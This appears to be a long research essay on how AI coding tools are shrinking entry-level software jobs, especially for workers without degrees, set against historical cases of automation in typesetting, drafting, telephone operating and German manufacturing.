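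The most useful account comes from Momentum Learning, a North Carolina school that had placed 400 graduates with 120 companies before it closed in April 2024. Jessica Mitsch Homes, a co-founder, told Axios in *Triangle coding bootcamp closes, citing AI* that the school had prepared for a downturn and expected to survive one. During 2023, however, companies began telling her that they weren't hiring because AI had automated much of their entry-level work. She did distinguish AI from the downturn, but employers may have found AI easier to cite than a shortage of money, and a founder may also prefer that explanation.

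The hiring slump alone could have closed many of these schools. Advertisements for software developers peaked in early 2022, according to *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* (Hollingsworth and Forster, 2026). Bootcamps were still turning out record numbers of graduates in 2023, when experienced developers who had just lost their jobs were competing for the same openings. Indeed's Hiring Lab found that developer advertisements rose almost 15% between February 2025 and mid-2026, while advertisements overall fell 7%, but were still about 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level.

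If the slump were the whole explanation, jobs for beginners should have fallen and recovered along with other developer jobs. *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work* (Westby, Modestino and Cheng, 2026) tested whether they fell together, using online job advertisements from the year before and the year after ChatGPT's release. Junior advertisements, defined as those asking for three years of experience or less, fell 14–15% relative to senior ones. The fall was larger than among other computing jobs, and there was no such fall in mechanical engineering, a technical field where AI has had much less effect.

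Westby and colleagues also examined why employers were requiring more experience on average. Employers could be asking for more experience in the same jobs, or advertising a larger share of senior jobs. Westby and colleagues found that higher requirements for the same jobs explained most of the rise. So employers now ask for experience that a newcomer doesn't have, even for jobs with the same titles as before. In the remaining junior advertisements, employers increasingly asked for problem solving, communication and attention to detail, and there was no similar shift toward specialized AI skills.

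The timing raises the same doubt as in the payroll records, because the change began almost as soon as ChatGPT came out. Westby and colleagues reply that rewriting an advertisement is quick and easy, so employers could have done it long before they reorganized their teams. Their comparison with other computing jobs accounts for the slump only if it hit all of those jobs about equally, and software development may have fallen further because it grew more during the boom. Iscenko and Curto Millet, also using advertisements, found that junior and senior vacancies fell roughly in parallel, so the result probably depends on which occupations a study includes and how it defines a junior job.

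Figures up to 2026 fit the idea that beginners have not shared in the recovery. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do*, reports on a study by the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, and the non-profit Girls Who Code. Between early 2022 and early 2026, the share of developer job ads open to people with no more than two years' experience fell from 19.3% to 14.1%, while the share requiring at least ten years rose from 10.7% to 15.9%. Advertised pay rose 26% for senior developers, to $173,000, and about 20% for entry-level ones, to $114,000.

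Shrinidhi Rao, who worked on the study, concludes that AI is raising the standard for beginners and that more people will need the kind of training a computer science degree provides. Girls Who Code teaches computing, so it has a reason to welcome that conclusion. A degree doesn't offer much protection against unemployment at the moment either. Unemployment among recent computing graduates is about 7.1%, according to Hollingsworth and Forster, partly because so many students enrolled during the boom. Workers without degrees now compete with those graduates for jobs that require experience neither group has.

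### Employers that dropped degree requirements

Before the slump, many large employers announced that they would stop requiring degrees. *Skills-Based Hiring* (Sigelman, Fuller and Martin, 2024), a study by the Burning Glass Institute and Harvard Business School, examined whether they then hired different people. It identified 11,300 roles (each a particular occupation at a particular large firm) whose advertisements had dropped a degree requirement since 2014. It then used the online career histories of 65 million workers to compare whom the firms hired before and after the change.

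In roles that dropped the degree requirement, the share of new hires without a bachelor's degree rose by about 3.5 percentage points on average. Only 3.6% of roles had dropped it, so the increase across the labor market was about 0.13 points (0.036 × 0.035), or roughly 97,000 of the 77 million people hired in 2023.

Firms varied widely around this average. About 37% of them, including Walmart, Apple and General Motors, hired about 18% more people without degrees into these roles and kept doing so. Another 45%, including Amazon and Oracle, changed their advertisements but not their hiring, and technology firms were over-represented in this group. The remaining 18%, such as Uber and Nike, made progress at first, then went back to their old pattern. Sigelman and colleagues suggest that hiring managers compare applicants with one another and often still prefer the one with a degree because that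 choice feels less risky.

Firms that followed through seem to have benefited, since the people they hired without degrees were more likely to stay than colleagues with degrees. But the study has no comparison group. Many employers dropped the degree requirement when workers were scarce, and they might have hired more people without degrees then even if they had kept it in their advertisements.

An average change of this size is too small to make up for a large fall in junior hiring. The firm in the earlier example hires 100 junior developers a year, 14 of them without degrees. If it drops its degree requirement and responds like the average firm, that number rises to 17 or 18. If it then cuts junior hiring by 40%, as in the Copilot study, the number falls to ten or eleven. A 20% cut would cancel the gain.

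More recent figures describe advertisements more than hiring. Bone, Ehlinger and Stephany, cited by Yu and Moon (2026) in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, analyzed about 11 million British advertisements from 2018 to 2024 and found that mentions of degree requirements for AI jobs fell by 15% while demand for those jobs grew. Opportunity@Work reports that 33 American states have committed to removing degree requirements from public jobs. These changes may help people without degrees, but Sigelman and colleagues found that almost half of the firms that changed their advertisements hired the same kind of people as before.

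### What junior developers say

Yu and Moon interviewed 14 people in South Korea in March 2026. Eight were students or recent graduates about to enter the software industry, and six were engineers with at least six years of experience at startups, mid-sized companies and large companies. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts, interviewed each for about 50 minutes, and sorted the transcripts into themes. South Korea is useful to study because workers there have adopted AI unusually fast and big technology companies have largely stopped hiring junior engineers in annual groups.

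Most of the experienced engineers said that AI now did the work they used to give to juniors. One startup founder had let many of his junior engineers go in late 2025 and saw no effect on productivity. He couldn't think of anything a junior did better than a Claude subscription costing 100,000 won, roughly $70. An engineer at a large company disagreed, saying that juniors there still did much the same work and learned much the same things, but now also used AI. Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programs at large companies may protect junior work that a startup would hand to AI. They present this as a hypothesis because it is based on a handful of people.

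The students described learning less when they used AI. One took two similar courses and could use ChatGPT for assignments in only one. He got the same grade in both but felt he learned much more in the course without it. He tried doing assignments unaided, but gave up when classmates using AI got nearly perfect scores. The senior engineers wanted to hire people with hands-on experience, and several assumed that a later generation, raised on AI, would be fine.

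For *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), Bastos and Ribeiro interviewed 13 interns and junior developers at Brazilian software companies. They report that the interviewees mostly used AI for work they knew how to check, such as web pages and simple database operations, and avoided it for business rules and system design. One made an exception on a financial project and let AI write a rule he didn't understand. The client found an error in it, and the team had to reverse operations.

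Because of AI, 12 of the 13 juniors had also stopped asking senior developers how to write something and instead asked whether their solution suited the project. That could be an improvement, since questions about design are closer to the tacit knowledge juniors need. But several said they forgot what they learned from AI sooner than what they worked out themselves, and one expected never to be as good as developers who had trained without AI.

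The Brazilian juniors sound more careful than the Korean students, perhaps because they had clients and reviewers who would notice a mistake. They may also have overstated their care, since nearly all of them said that AI makes people dependent, but nearly all denied that they had become dependent themselves.

Almost everyone in the Brazilian study thought it had become harder to get a first job. One participant said that companies expect even interns to have experience. Only two participants explicitly blamed AI, while three described a generally difficult market. Bastos and Ribeiro caution that entry-level hiring in technology was already shrinking for other reasons.

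These interviews support Heck's worry that a job can survive while teaching less, but they provide little evidence about people without degrees. Everyone in the Korean study had or was pursuing a degree in electrical engineering or computer science, and the Brazilian study doesn't report education. Neither could include people who had tried to become programmers and failed. In his testimony, Heck describes a worker named Keylin but doesn't give his education. Keylin used AI to learn technical skills and write better applications, then received automated rejections almost instantly. He felt that AI had made him better at his job but had also made it harder to get another. Opportunity@Work chose his story to make a point, but it matches what Galdin and Silbert found on Freelancer.com, where easy access to AI made good applications less informative.

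### Apprenticeships

An apprenticeship in software would solve several of these problems. The apprentice earns a wage while learning, works beside experienced developers, and finishes with job experience that the next employer can check. The Korean engineer's account of his large company suggests that a formal program can also keep junior tasks for people even when automating them would be cheaper. In Brazil, one junior developer learned to program by hand because his team leader distrusted AI, and another had structured training in how to use it.

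Employers still have to pay for apprenticeships, and cheap coding agents make an apprentice as hard to justify as any other junior developer. According to Heck, American tax law adds to the problem because companies can deduct the full cost of an AI system immediately but face limits on deducting the cost of training workers to use it. Removing those limits would help a little, but subsidizing apprentices' wages would probably help more because wages are the larger cost.

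### Building software without being hired

The hopeful argument is that people may no longer need a junior coding job. An AI agent can write a working program from a plain description, so someone who knows a trade could build software for it, then sell the software or use it at work, without having to persuade an employer that they can code. Heck sees promise in this and suggests that the best use of AI may be to give it to people who know exactly what is broken in their own work. A junior developer in Brazil described a product manager who was already using an AI agent to do things that had previously required a developer.

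Some older evidence suggests that AI can favor people with less formal education. Westby and colleagues cite a study of 1,300 listed Chinese companies between 2007 and 2018, in which firms that adopted AI employed more workers without academic training and fewer with it. The study covered earlier kinds of AI, and the workers were employees, not people selling their own software.

People who learn to program outside university have rarely aimed to sell software. In Eggleston's survey, 91% had gone to a bootcamp to get a programming job and 2% to start a company. Only about 4% were freelancing or running a business afterwards, compared with 9% before. This might change now that AI tools let one person build much more, but customers can use those tools too. A café owner who might once have paid a self-taught programmer $2,000 for a booking page can now ask an agent for one. Westby and colleagues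 cite research finding that demand for writing and coding work on freelancing websites fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, and that the remaining jobs were more complex.

People who build software to sell therefore need something their customers can't easily get from an agent, such as knowledge of an industry, a reputation, or a willingness to take responsibility when the program fails. Many people without degrees know an industry well. Taking responsibility is harder for someone who can't read the code, as the Brazilian financial project showed, though agents are getting better at finding their own mistakes. The product manager is probably the more typical case. She gained a new ability but remained a product manager, and the company had one less reason to hire a junior developer.

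None of these studies counts the people who earn a living from software they built with AI, or records their education and income. A few well-known successes would be weak evidence of the average person's chances, just as the results of a bootcamp's best graduates were.

### Following people into the occupation

The most important missing evidence is a record of what happens to the same people over time. Heck told the Senate that current labor statistics are inadequate for judging AI's effect on workers, and asked for better data on individual careers. The Current Population Survey returns to each address over at most 16 months, long enough to observe a job change but not a career. Eggleston asked graduates about their lives only once, after they had finished. The interviewers spoke to students before their first job and to juniors after it, but not to the same people at both stages.

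The career histories that Sigelman and colleagues used could fill part of the gap. The Burning Glass Institute has already used career histories to study women with computer science degrees. Researchers could do the same for people who list no degree, comparing how long those who got a first programming job in 2018, 2022 and 2025 stayed and whether they moved up. Online profiles would still leave out many people who never got that first job. To include them, researchers would have to match enrollment lists from bootcamps and community colleges to tax or payroll records, so that the data covered people who finished a course and went back to restaurant work as well as those who became developers.

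## Typesetting: what automation did to a trade learned on the job

Nobody can yet follow a group of would-be programmers from their first course to the end of their careers, but the history of typesetting shows how automating a trade can end. Typesetters, also called compositors, turned written text into pages of metal type for the printing press. They learned the trade on the job, without college, and earned more than most factory workers. Between the 1960s and the 1990s, computers took over nearly all of their work. Printers in New York negotiated a settlement, while those in London lost their jobs.

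### Six years instead of college

A hand compositor picked metal letters out of a case one at a time, built them into lines in a small tray, and locked the finished page into a frame weighing about fifty pounds. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Outlook in Printing Occupations* (1953), a compositor also needed enough English to catch errors in the text and enough arithmetic to work out page spacing.

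An apprenticeship was almost the only way to qualify for a job in a union shop. Applicants were usually between 18 and 30 and had finished high school. They trained for six years, combining paid work with classes and correspondence courses, and their pay rose from 30–40% of the full rate to 80–90%. Apprentices who finished became journeymen, or fully qualified craftsmen, and normally belonged to the International Typographical Union (ITU), whose card signaled that a worker was qualified, much as a degree does.

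The pay was good. In March 1950, production workers at newspapers averaged $2.12 an hour, 48% more than the $1.43 average for all manufacturing.

The trade did not require a degree, but it was hard to enter. Unions and employers agreed on how many apprentices a shop could have for each journeyman, and in New York there was usually a waiting list. Nearly all skilled printers were men. In *Cold Type* (1988), an anthropological study of the city's newspaper workers, Hochwald reports that the few women she met in the ITU had got in because the union organized a shop where they already worked. In Edinburgh, employers trained women to replace striking men in 1872, and women remained in the Scottish trade until strikes around 1910 forced employers to stop training them. In *Brothers* (1983), which draws on interviews with fifty skilled print craftsmen, Cockburn argues that men turned differences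 in physical strength into a claim on the best jobs.

### From metal type to the reporter's keyboard

| Technology | How it worked | What it left for compositors |
|---|---|---|
| Linotype, from 1886 | An operator typed the text and the machine cast each line in molten lead | Typing, corrections, assembling pages |
| Punched tape, 1950s–60s | Paper tape from a news agency or computer drove the casting machine | Less typing, corrections, assembling pages |
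| Photocomposition, 1950s–70s | A machine photographed letters onto film or paper | Typing, pasting columns onto pages |
| Direct entry, 1970s–80s | Journalists' own typing went straight to the typesetting machine | Pasting columns onto pages |
| Desktop publishing, after 1985 | One person at an office computer wrote, set and laid out the page | Almost nothing |

Direct entry, which let the reporter's typing drive the typesetting machine, did the most damage to the trade. Until then, a reporter typed a story, an editor corrected it, and a compositor typed it again. Direct entry made that second typing unnecessary, however fast or accurate the compositor was.

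The Linotype had not had this effect, although it raised a printer's output by a similar amount. Hochwald cites estimates of a fourfold to tenfold gain from the Linotype and another gain of the same size from computerized typesetting. In the 1890s demand for print kept up with the gain, as printing became cheaper, advertising became a regular part of newspapers, and commuters began reading a paper on the way to work. By the 1970s readers and advertisers had been moving to radio and television for years, and the number of English-language daily newspapers in New York had fallen from eight in 1960 to four in 1970.

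The union had also gained control of the Linotype. Whitelaw Reid, publisher of the *New York Tribune*, had invested in the machine and meant to use it to get rid of the union. The replacement workers he tried to train made mistakes and left machines idle, and the ITU argued that only experienced printers could run them properly. At the end of a 15-year strike, he agreed that union members would do the work. Printers in the 1970s could not argue this so easily, because they learned the new equipment in only eight weeks, from instructors they scorned as "typists".

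### New York: jobs for life and no apprentices

On December 8, 1962, the ITU's New York local, known as "Big Six", went on strike. In *The Long Goodbye*, Sherman describes the dispute as fundamentally about new technology. The publishers wanted unlimited use of punched tape from outside news agencies and an end to the "bogus" work rule, under which printers reset advertisements that had arrived ready to print. The strike lasted 114 days and stopped all eight papers, one of them permanently.

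The settlement favored the printers, and in 1965 the publishers gave up their right to new forms of automation, according to *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away*. When the *New York Post* tried to use a computer that could prepare text about ten times as fast as a Linotype operator, the union demanded half of the wages saved. Time's *Newsmen v. Printers* reports that the paper's owner, Dorothy Schiff, gave up the machine instead. Big Six sometimes traded jobs for money. When three papers merged in 1966, it accepted the loss of 400 jobs in return for eight weeks' severance pay.

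The union could win because a newspaper could not come out without compositors, but by 1974 it could. In an account that History of Information reproduces, the local's president, Bertram Powers, disguised himself as an apprentice to get into a trade show in 1973, and a salesman told him that the latest equipment could make unionized printers irrelevant. When Big Six struck the *Daily News* in May 1974, the paper printed two million copies a day without the union's members.

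Two months later the union and the publishers signed an eleven-year contract. The *Times* and the *Daily News* could automate as much as they liked, and in return they guaranteed every printer then employed a job for life. They would cut staff only by not replacing people who retired or left. Printers who retired at certain times would receive between $2,500 and $4,000. History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation* puts the number protected at 1,785 employees and regular substitutes, 810 of them at the *Times*. Hochwald's figure of about 2,500 may include printers at the *Post*, which signed a similar contract soon afterwards.

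Relying on attrition protected current printers' jobs but closed the trade to newcomers. If printers worked for 40 years on average, a workforce of 1,785 would need about 45 newcomers a year to stay the same size. Eleven years without hiring would remove about 490 places without any dismissals. Time's *New York Goes Modern* reports that members approved the contract by 1,009 votes to 41, but the people who might have filled those places had no vote. Critics at the time said the union had given away the rights of future workers to protect a privileged few.

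The apprenticeships might well have disappeared anyway. As early as 1951, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected fewer openings for apprentice compositors, though it predicted that men already in the trade had a good chance of keeping their jobs indefinitely. By 1974 the *Daily News* could print without any compositors, so Big Six had little leverage to bargain for apprentices. The contract's main achievement was getting lifetime jobs for people the publishers no longer needed.

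The 1974 contract protected printers' incomes well. A printer on the day shift earned $292 a week under it, and by 1980–81 the base rate was $565, which roughly kept up with the decade's high inflation. Workers in the other newspaper crafts earned $430 to $480. The retirement payment was worth only two or three months' wages, too little to retire on or start a business with, and fewer printers took it than the publishers had expected.

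The printers who stayed often had too little to do. Helen Zalph, a printer at the *Daily News*, said in a 1981 interview, published by History Matters as *They Have Largely Destroyed The Pride Of Craft*, that half the printers had gone and the rest were together doing about twice the work as before, with capacity to spare. That implies about four times as much work per printer. She valued the guarantee, but said that the computer now handled the typefaces and sizes that printers used to have to know. Anyone else who touched hot metal was once chased off the floor, but now a reporter could correct a story on a screen without the printers seeing it.

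The printers lost status but little or no income. They had kept their wages, union and jobs, but the skill that had made them hard to replace no longer counted for much. Hochwald found a similar mood in the composing rooms, where men joked uneasily that they resembled the Linotypes waiting to be sold for scrap. The printers she met had chosen to stay, and some of those who left may have felt worse.

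Similar guarantees lasted for decades elsewhere, and employers offered workers money to give them up. In the late 1990s, the *Chicago Sun-Times* still had 96 protected printers, according to *Chicago Sun-Times Printers Win Age Bias Ruling*, from the Communications Workers of America (CWA), which the typographers had by then joined. The paper planned to move 15 of them to door-to-door sales, a job it already contracted out, or offer them $53,104 to leave. CWA also reported a voluntary offer of $70,000 to about 90 workers with lifetime guarantees in Detroit. Employers evidently came to value the guarantees at far more than $4,000.

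In *Printers face automation* (1980), a study of work and retirement among the printers, Rogers and Friedman presented the New York settlement as an example for other industries. The settlement suits a trade in which older workers hold most of the jobs and employers can wait for them to retire, but it gives nothing to people still trying to get in.

### London: mass dismissal

British print unions had even more control over hiring. Blissett explains in *Fatally Divided?* that only union members could fill production vacancies on national newspapers. At Rupert Murdoch's News International, the union put forward a single applicant for each vacancy. A year-long dispute at Times Newspapers over staffing cuts and direct entry ended in 1979 with a victory for the workshop representatives, who became more confident about refusing later compromises.

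One of those compromises resembled the New York bargain. SOGAT, which represented most of the less skilled production workers and many of the skilled ones, adopted a national policy of relaxing rules about who could do which task in return for job security. Its production representatives at News International refused to implement the policy. Meanwhile, the company was equipping a new plant at Wapping in east London, which it said was for a new paper called the *London Post*. In June 1985, maintenance workers warned that the company was preparing to print all its titles there with a different workforce. The production representatives did not attend the meeting where the evidence was to be presented.

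On January 24, 1986, about 5,500 workers went on strike, and the company dismissed them all. The TUC, Britain's trade union federation, reports in *The Wapping Dispute* that 670 printers at the new plant did the work of 6,800. The unions picketed the plant and asked workers at other firms to take action in support, which had recently become unlawful. When the unions refused to stop, the High Court seized their assets. According to Hackney Museum's *The Wapping Dispute (1986-1987)*, there were 1,262 arrests and 410 police injuries before the unions gave up in February 1987.

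Historians disagree about whether the unions could have won. Several argue that the technology and the hostile legal climate made defeat certain. Others blame divisions by occupation, region, politics or sex, or the decision to stop the unlawful action after the court seized the unions' money. Blissett also blames personal hatreds among union leaders. He is a former union official, and his evidence comes from interviews with participants recalling old quarrels, which may make personalities seem more important than they were.

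The unions in New York and London used different tactics, but the London dispute also came twelve years later, when the technology was better, and took place under different laws and with a different owner. The comparison therefore can't show that British printers would have received lifetime jobs if they had asked earlier. It does suggest that their bargaining position was strongest before the publisher could print without them. In both cities, an apprenticeship no longer led to a career as a compositor.

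### Who got the new work

*Toil and Technology* (Bessen, 2015) uses typesetting to argue that computers mostly move work to different jobs rather than abolish it. Desktop publishing meant fewer typographers but more graphic designers. *Desktop Publishing's Legacy*, from the printing trade publisher WhatTheyThink, reports that American firms that prepared pages and plates for printers had 70,000 employees in 1987 and 25,000 at a later count, while employment in book, magazine and miscellaneous publishing rose from 176,000 to 300,000.

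These figures don't show how many compositors became designers. Hochwald found that most of the new jobs at New York's newspapers were clerical, with little chance of promotion, and that employers regarded them as women's work. The rest were technical and professional jobs open to both sexes. Women gained from this, since the old trade had kept them out, but the clerical jobs did not lead to a craftsman's wage after six years, as the old trade had.

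The route to better work also became less dependable. Bessen reports that the median graphic designer's pay had been flat for 30 years, while the top tenth earned six-figure salaries. Schools kept teaching print design after demand had moved to websites and phones. Employers were reluctant to train people who might leave, the problem Becker described. The most successful designers taught themselves and built reputations. Across the occupations that used computers most, pay rose faster for experienced workers than for new hires, and faster for college graduates than for people with only a high school education. Self-teaching worked best for exceptionally able people, while apprenticeship had also served ordinary trainees.

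### What the printers did politically

Printers had long been politically active. In the 1880s, while Reid was keeping union members out of the *Tribune*, the ITU threatened to boycott the Republican Party if it nominated him for president. The party nominated James G. Blaine, partly in response, and lost the election. The printers wanted to operate the Linotype themselves, and they were angry at Reid for using it against them.

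In the 1970s and 1980s Hochwald kept hearing that "you can't stop progress", in tones from resigned to enthusiastic. Powers had said in 1963 that the union must accept "the inevitability of automation". People who see a technology as inevitable have little reason to demand laws about it, and these printers also had secure jobs. Government seems to have felt little pressure over the loss of blue-collar jobs in New York generally. Freeman, in *Working Class New York*, calls the official and civic response "muted".

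In one campaign about the new machines themselves, newspaper activists and the New York Committee on Occupational Safety and Health pressed for the safe use of video display terminals, with support from feminist and health networks. The campaign is a small example of workers seeking protective rules for a technology without trying to stop it. The rules would have helped people who worked at the terminals, but not people the terminals had replaced.

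The introduction to Neuschatz's interview *As the Ink Fades* (2017) attributes the union's decline to its failure to adapt as printing moved from the type shop to the office. A planned merger with the Newspaper Guild, which represented journalists and clerical staff, might have kept printers and the new computer jobs in one organization, but the ITU's board rejected it in 1981. Some of the decline had begun before computers arrived. The ITU was famous for its two competing internal political parties, but by 1980 one of them had held power for more than two decades.

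No study seems to have compared how displaced printers voted in public elections before and after their displacement, so it is unknown whether their votes changed. Election results can't show this, because some 2,000 printers were too few to show up in the returns of a city of more than seven million. The evidence on the London strikers seems no better, although politics clearly affected them, since Parliament had outlawed one of their main tactics before the dispute began. Nobody seems to have surveyed the young people who would have become apprentices either. Evidence on how people vote after automation therefore has to come from larger studies.

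### How far programming resembles typesetting

Few programmers have a union that could negotiate lifetime jobs. But Raymond and Dillon found a similar adjustment at firms that adopted Copilot, where hiring fell and departures did not detectably rise. Hiring can therefore fall without a contract that gives up future jobs. In New York, the union's contribution was to make existing workers' job security enforceable.

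Compositors also controlled entry to their trade, through apprentice ratios and the union card, which let them limit competition for their own jobs. In software, employers decide who gets in, and no organization of programmers controls the number of trainees. That made programming easier to enter, including for women, but it also means nobody can insist on training places. Programmers have less power to stop production too. A newspaper that missed a day lost that day's sales for good, while most software keeps running for some time if its developers walk out, and a company can hire replacements in another city or country.

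The work that disappeared looks more alike in the two trades. Compositors turned other people's text into a form a machine could print, much as junior developers turn written requests into code. Direct entry let writers do without compositors, and coding agents now let product managers do without junior developers. Compositors kept the work that needed a good eye, such as arranging columns on a page, for a few years longer, but Hochwald was already describing a program that would reduce page layout to a keystroke.

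The Linotype is the most encouraging precedent for programmers, because demand for print then grew fast enough to employ more people. Demand for software might grow that fast too. But in the 1890s growth also brought in apprentices, because the union had made apprenticeship the normal way to learn the machine. A software company whose business doubles can meet the extra demand with coding agents and experienced developers, and no rule requires it to train anyone.

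## Drafting and telephone operating: two contrasting cases

Typesetting is an extreme case, because computers eventually did almost the whole job. Drafters also lost much of their work to computers, but the occupation still exists and most people in it have no bachelor's degree. Dial telephones eliminated most local operators' jobs, yet the next generation of young women was about as likely to find work as the one before.

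### How people moved up from tracing

Drafters turn an engineer's or architect's ideas into exact drawings that a workshop or builder can follow. Before computers, a beginner in a large drawing office might start as a tracer, copying finished pencil drawings in ink onto translucent cloth so the office could make prints. The next job was to draw single parts from a senior colleague's layout and add the measurements. Experienced drafters worked out the layouts themselves, and some became designers, who decided how the parts of a machine should fit together. A high school drawing course or a technical school certificate was often enough to start, and some drafters studied at night and became engineers.

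Tracing was useful in the same two ways as a junior developer's first tickets. The office got its copies, and the tracer spent months looking closely at how experienced people had solved problems.

Computer-aided design (CAD), which engineers developed in the 1960s, removed most of this beginner's work. Inman's *Architects and CAD* (2009) describes the T-squares, triangles, stencils and electric erasers of an architect's office as obsolete, because the software draws flawless lines and lettering and a drafter can erase a mistake with one key. Drafters no longer need to trace drawings, because a computer can copy them, and the software can also work out many of the dimensions. CAD automated much less of the thinking behind the drawings. Carter, in a review of software for mechanical engineers, wrote that companies often used CAD only to computerize their manual methods, and that it gave designers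 little help in forming ideas.

### Forecasts for drafters

Salzman (1989) found in *Computer-aided design* that drafting employment in the aerospace and car industries rose as companies adopted more CAD, though many people had expected it to fall. He also expected software flaws and constant product changes to limit how far companies could automate design itself, and thought companies that tried would give up some innovation. These limits probably protect junior developers less, because CAD in the 1980s followed rules that programmers had written in advance, while a coding agent can start from a plain-language request.

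The rise in employment doesn't prove that CAD created drafting jobs, because growing companies may have bought more CAD software. *Firm-Level Automation* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) found that Dutch firms that automate add jobs faster than firms that don't, but their job growth slows markedly around the time they automate. If an aircraft maker would have hired 20% more drafters without CAD but hired only 10% more with it, its drafting staff grew even though CAD reduced hiring. The same problem arises with Copilot, whose early adopters were also growing faster than other firms.

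Giordano (1992), in *Automation and the Design Process*, still thought that drafting and design might see the most far-reaching changes in automated work. American companies employ fewer drafters now than in the 1980s, so the pessimistic forecasts may have been early rather than wrong. Factory closures probably account for some of the decline, though.

Mike Cooley, an engineer and union leader at Lucas Aerospace in Britain, worried less about the number of jobs. In *Architect or Bee?* (1980), he argued that employers would use computers to separate the imaginative part of design from the rest, leaving many design staff to work at the machine's pace and lose the tacit knowledge they had gained from drawing. Drafting's survival as an occupation doesn't refute his argument, because drafters can keep their jobs while learning less from them. Heck told the Senate much the same about customer service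 work that AI takes over.

### Did the way into engineering close?

The Bureau of Labor Statistics table that shows who works in computing also covers drafters and the professions they might hope to join.

| Occupation | No bachelor's degree (%) | Associate's degree as highest (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Architectural and civil drafters | 71.5 | 32.0 |
| Other drafters | 74.9 | 34.8 |
| Mechanical engineers | 17.7 | 7.3 |
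| Civil engineers | 11.9 | 3.6 |
| Architects | 9.1 | 2.8 |

Drafting is therefore much more open to people without a bachelor's degree than any of the main computing jobs. But drafters are about twice as likely as support or network workers to have an associate's degree. Two-year courses, which students have to pay for, may have taken over some of the teaching that tracers used to get in the drawing office while earning a wage.

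The table suggests that people without degrees could still get into engineering after CAD arrived, but it doesn't record people's earlier jobs, so it can't show whether drafters still become engineers. If engineers work from age 25 to 65, with equal numbers at every age, and nobody without a degree had become a mechanical engineer since 1990, then all those without a degree in 2023 would be 58 or older. That age group makes up about 17.5% of engineers. Every one of them would have to lack a degree to account for the 17.7% in the table, so some people without degrees must have entered after 1990.

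Those people may have come from technicians' jobs or the armed forces instead of drafting, and the share without degrees may once have been much higher. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare the careers of people who started drafting in 1970 and in 1995. Even if fewer of the later group became engineers, CAD might not be the reason, because employers could also choose from a growing supply of graduates.

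### Replacing operators one city at a time

In the early 1900s, an operator connected each telephone call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) studies the period from 1920 to 1940, when AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, replaced many operators with dial telephones and mechanical switches.

Telephone operating was one of the most common first jobs for young women. AT&T looked for high school graduates with a pleasant voice and steady temper, and it paid better than alternatives such as factory work. It did not hire Black operators until after 1940. In 1920 about 4% of young, white, American-born working women were operators, but up to 40% of operators left each year, so many more women held the job at some point. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that about 14% of white, American-born women born around 1900 did.

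In cities of under 100,000 people, AT&T typically switched every subscriber to dial at once. It automated mainly because its growing network needed ever more operators. Larger cities usually came first, but similar cities could switch many years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, got it in 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross found the dates in AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They compared 261 smaller cities that had switched by 1940 with about 2,600 that had not, before and after the change. Researchers used GitHub's contract reviews to make a similar comparison for Copilot, but over months instead of years.

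The number of young operators fell by 50–80% almost immediately after a city switched to dial service. Nationally, the telephone industry's total number of operators still rose, from about 135,000 in 1920 to 153,000 in 1940, but the number who were young, white, American-born women fell from about 92,000 to 42,000. The remaining operators handled long-distance, information and emergency calls, which required more experience. This is an old example of seniority-biased change, and it shows that the size of an occupation can be a poor guide to beginners' prospects.

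### What happened to the operators

To find out what became of individual operators, Feigenbaum and Gross had to trace women who often changed their surnames when they married. They used family trees on the genealogy website FamilySearch to find about 27,500 operators in the next census, ten years later. They then compared these operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighborhoods.

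Operators in cities that switched to dial were about 8 percentage points less likely to be telephone company operators a decade later, a fall of roughly a third. Those who had been over 25 did worst and were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Women who stayed in work were in occupations that paid around 5% less than the ones they would otherwise have had, and were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

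The average effects were smaller because many operators would have left the job anyway and so lost little. Women who had made a career of operating lost one of the few careers open to them. The government's Women's Bureau surveyed 78 displaced operators and found that 51 had jobs a year later, 18 of them with the telephone company. Many had been unemployed in between and ended up with lower pay.

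### What happened to the next generation

Young women who came of age after the switch were about as likely to have jobs as before. Among those who worked, the share in telephone operating fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share in restaurant work rose by 0.8 points and the share working as typists and secretaries rose by 0.5 points. Secretaries earned about as much as operators, but restaurant workers earned less. Women aged 16 to 20 were the most likely to end up in restaurant work.

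The estimated change in the overall employment rate is almost zero, with a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points either way. The lost operating jobs equaled about 0.7% of all young women in these cities, working or not, so the study can't quite rule out that employers failed to replace most of them. It also found no clear fall in pay, though a 10% change in either direction would be within its margin of error.

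Feigenbaum and Gross's best explanation for why employment held up was that other employers created new jobs for young women who would previously have gone to the telephone company. Most of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that had not employed secretaries before. A doctor, for example, might now hire a stenographer to take notes. Cheaper telephone service did not explain the result, since companies often raised their rates when they introduced dialing. Dialing also saved businesses little time, less than an hour and a half a year for each telephone.

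This adjustment didn't happen everywhere. Where the Depression was most severe, young women's employment fell after the switch. Cities that depended heavily on manufacturing also did worse, perhaps because factories offered women fewer alternatives. When hiring is slow, as it is now at American firms, the loss of one kind of entry-level job can therefore leave fewer people employed.

The new jobs were also in offices, which were expanding and unaffected by the dial telephone. For a young person who can't become a programmer today, AI can also do much of the work of secretaries and customer service representatives, and user support pays far less than software development.

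### Robots in Germany

Telephone automation mainly hurt existing workers and spared most of those who came after. Industrial robots in Germany had nearly the opposite effect. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) used social security records to study 402 local areas between 1994 and 2014. They estimated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries, since some industries, such as carmaking, installed far more robots than others, such as instrument making. To avoid mistaking a boom in a German industry for an effect of robots, they predicted robot adoption from adoption in the same industries in other rich countries.

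Each extra robot meant about 1.7 fewer manufacturing jobs and about two more jobs elsewhere, mostly in business services such as computing, cleaning and security. Both figures are imprecise, but there was no sign of a fall in total employment.

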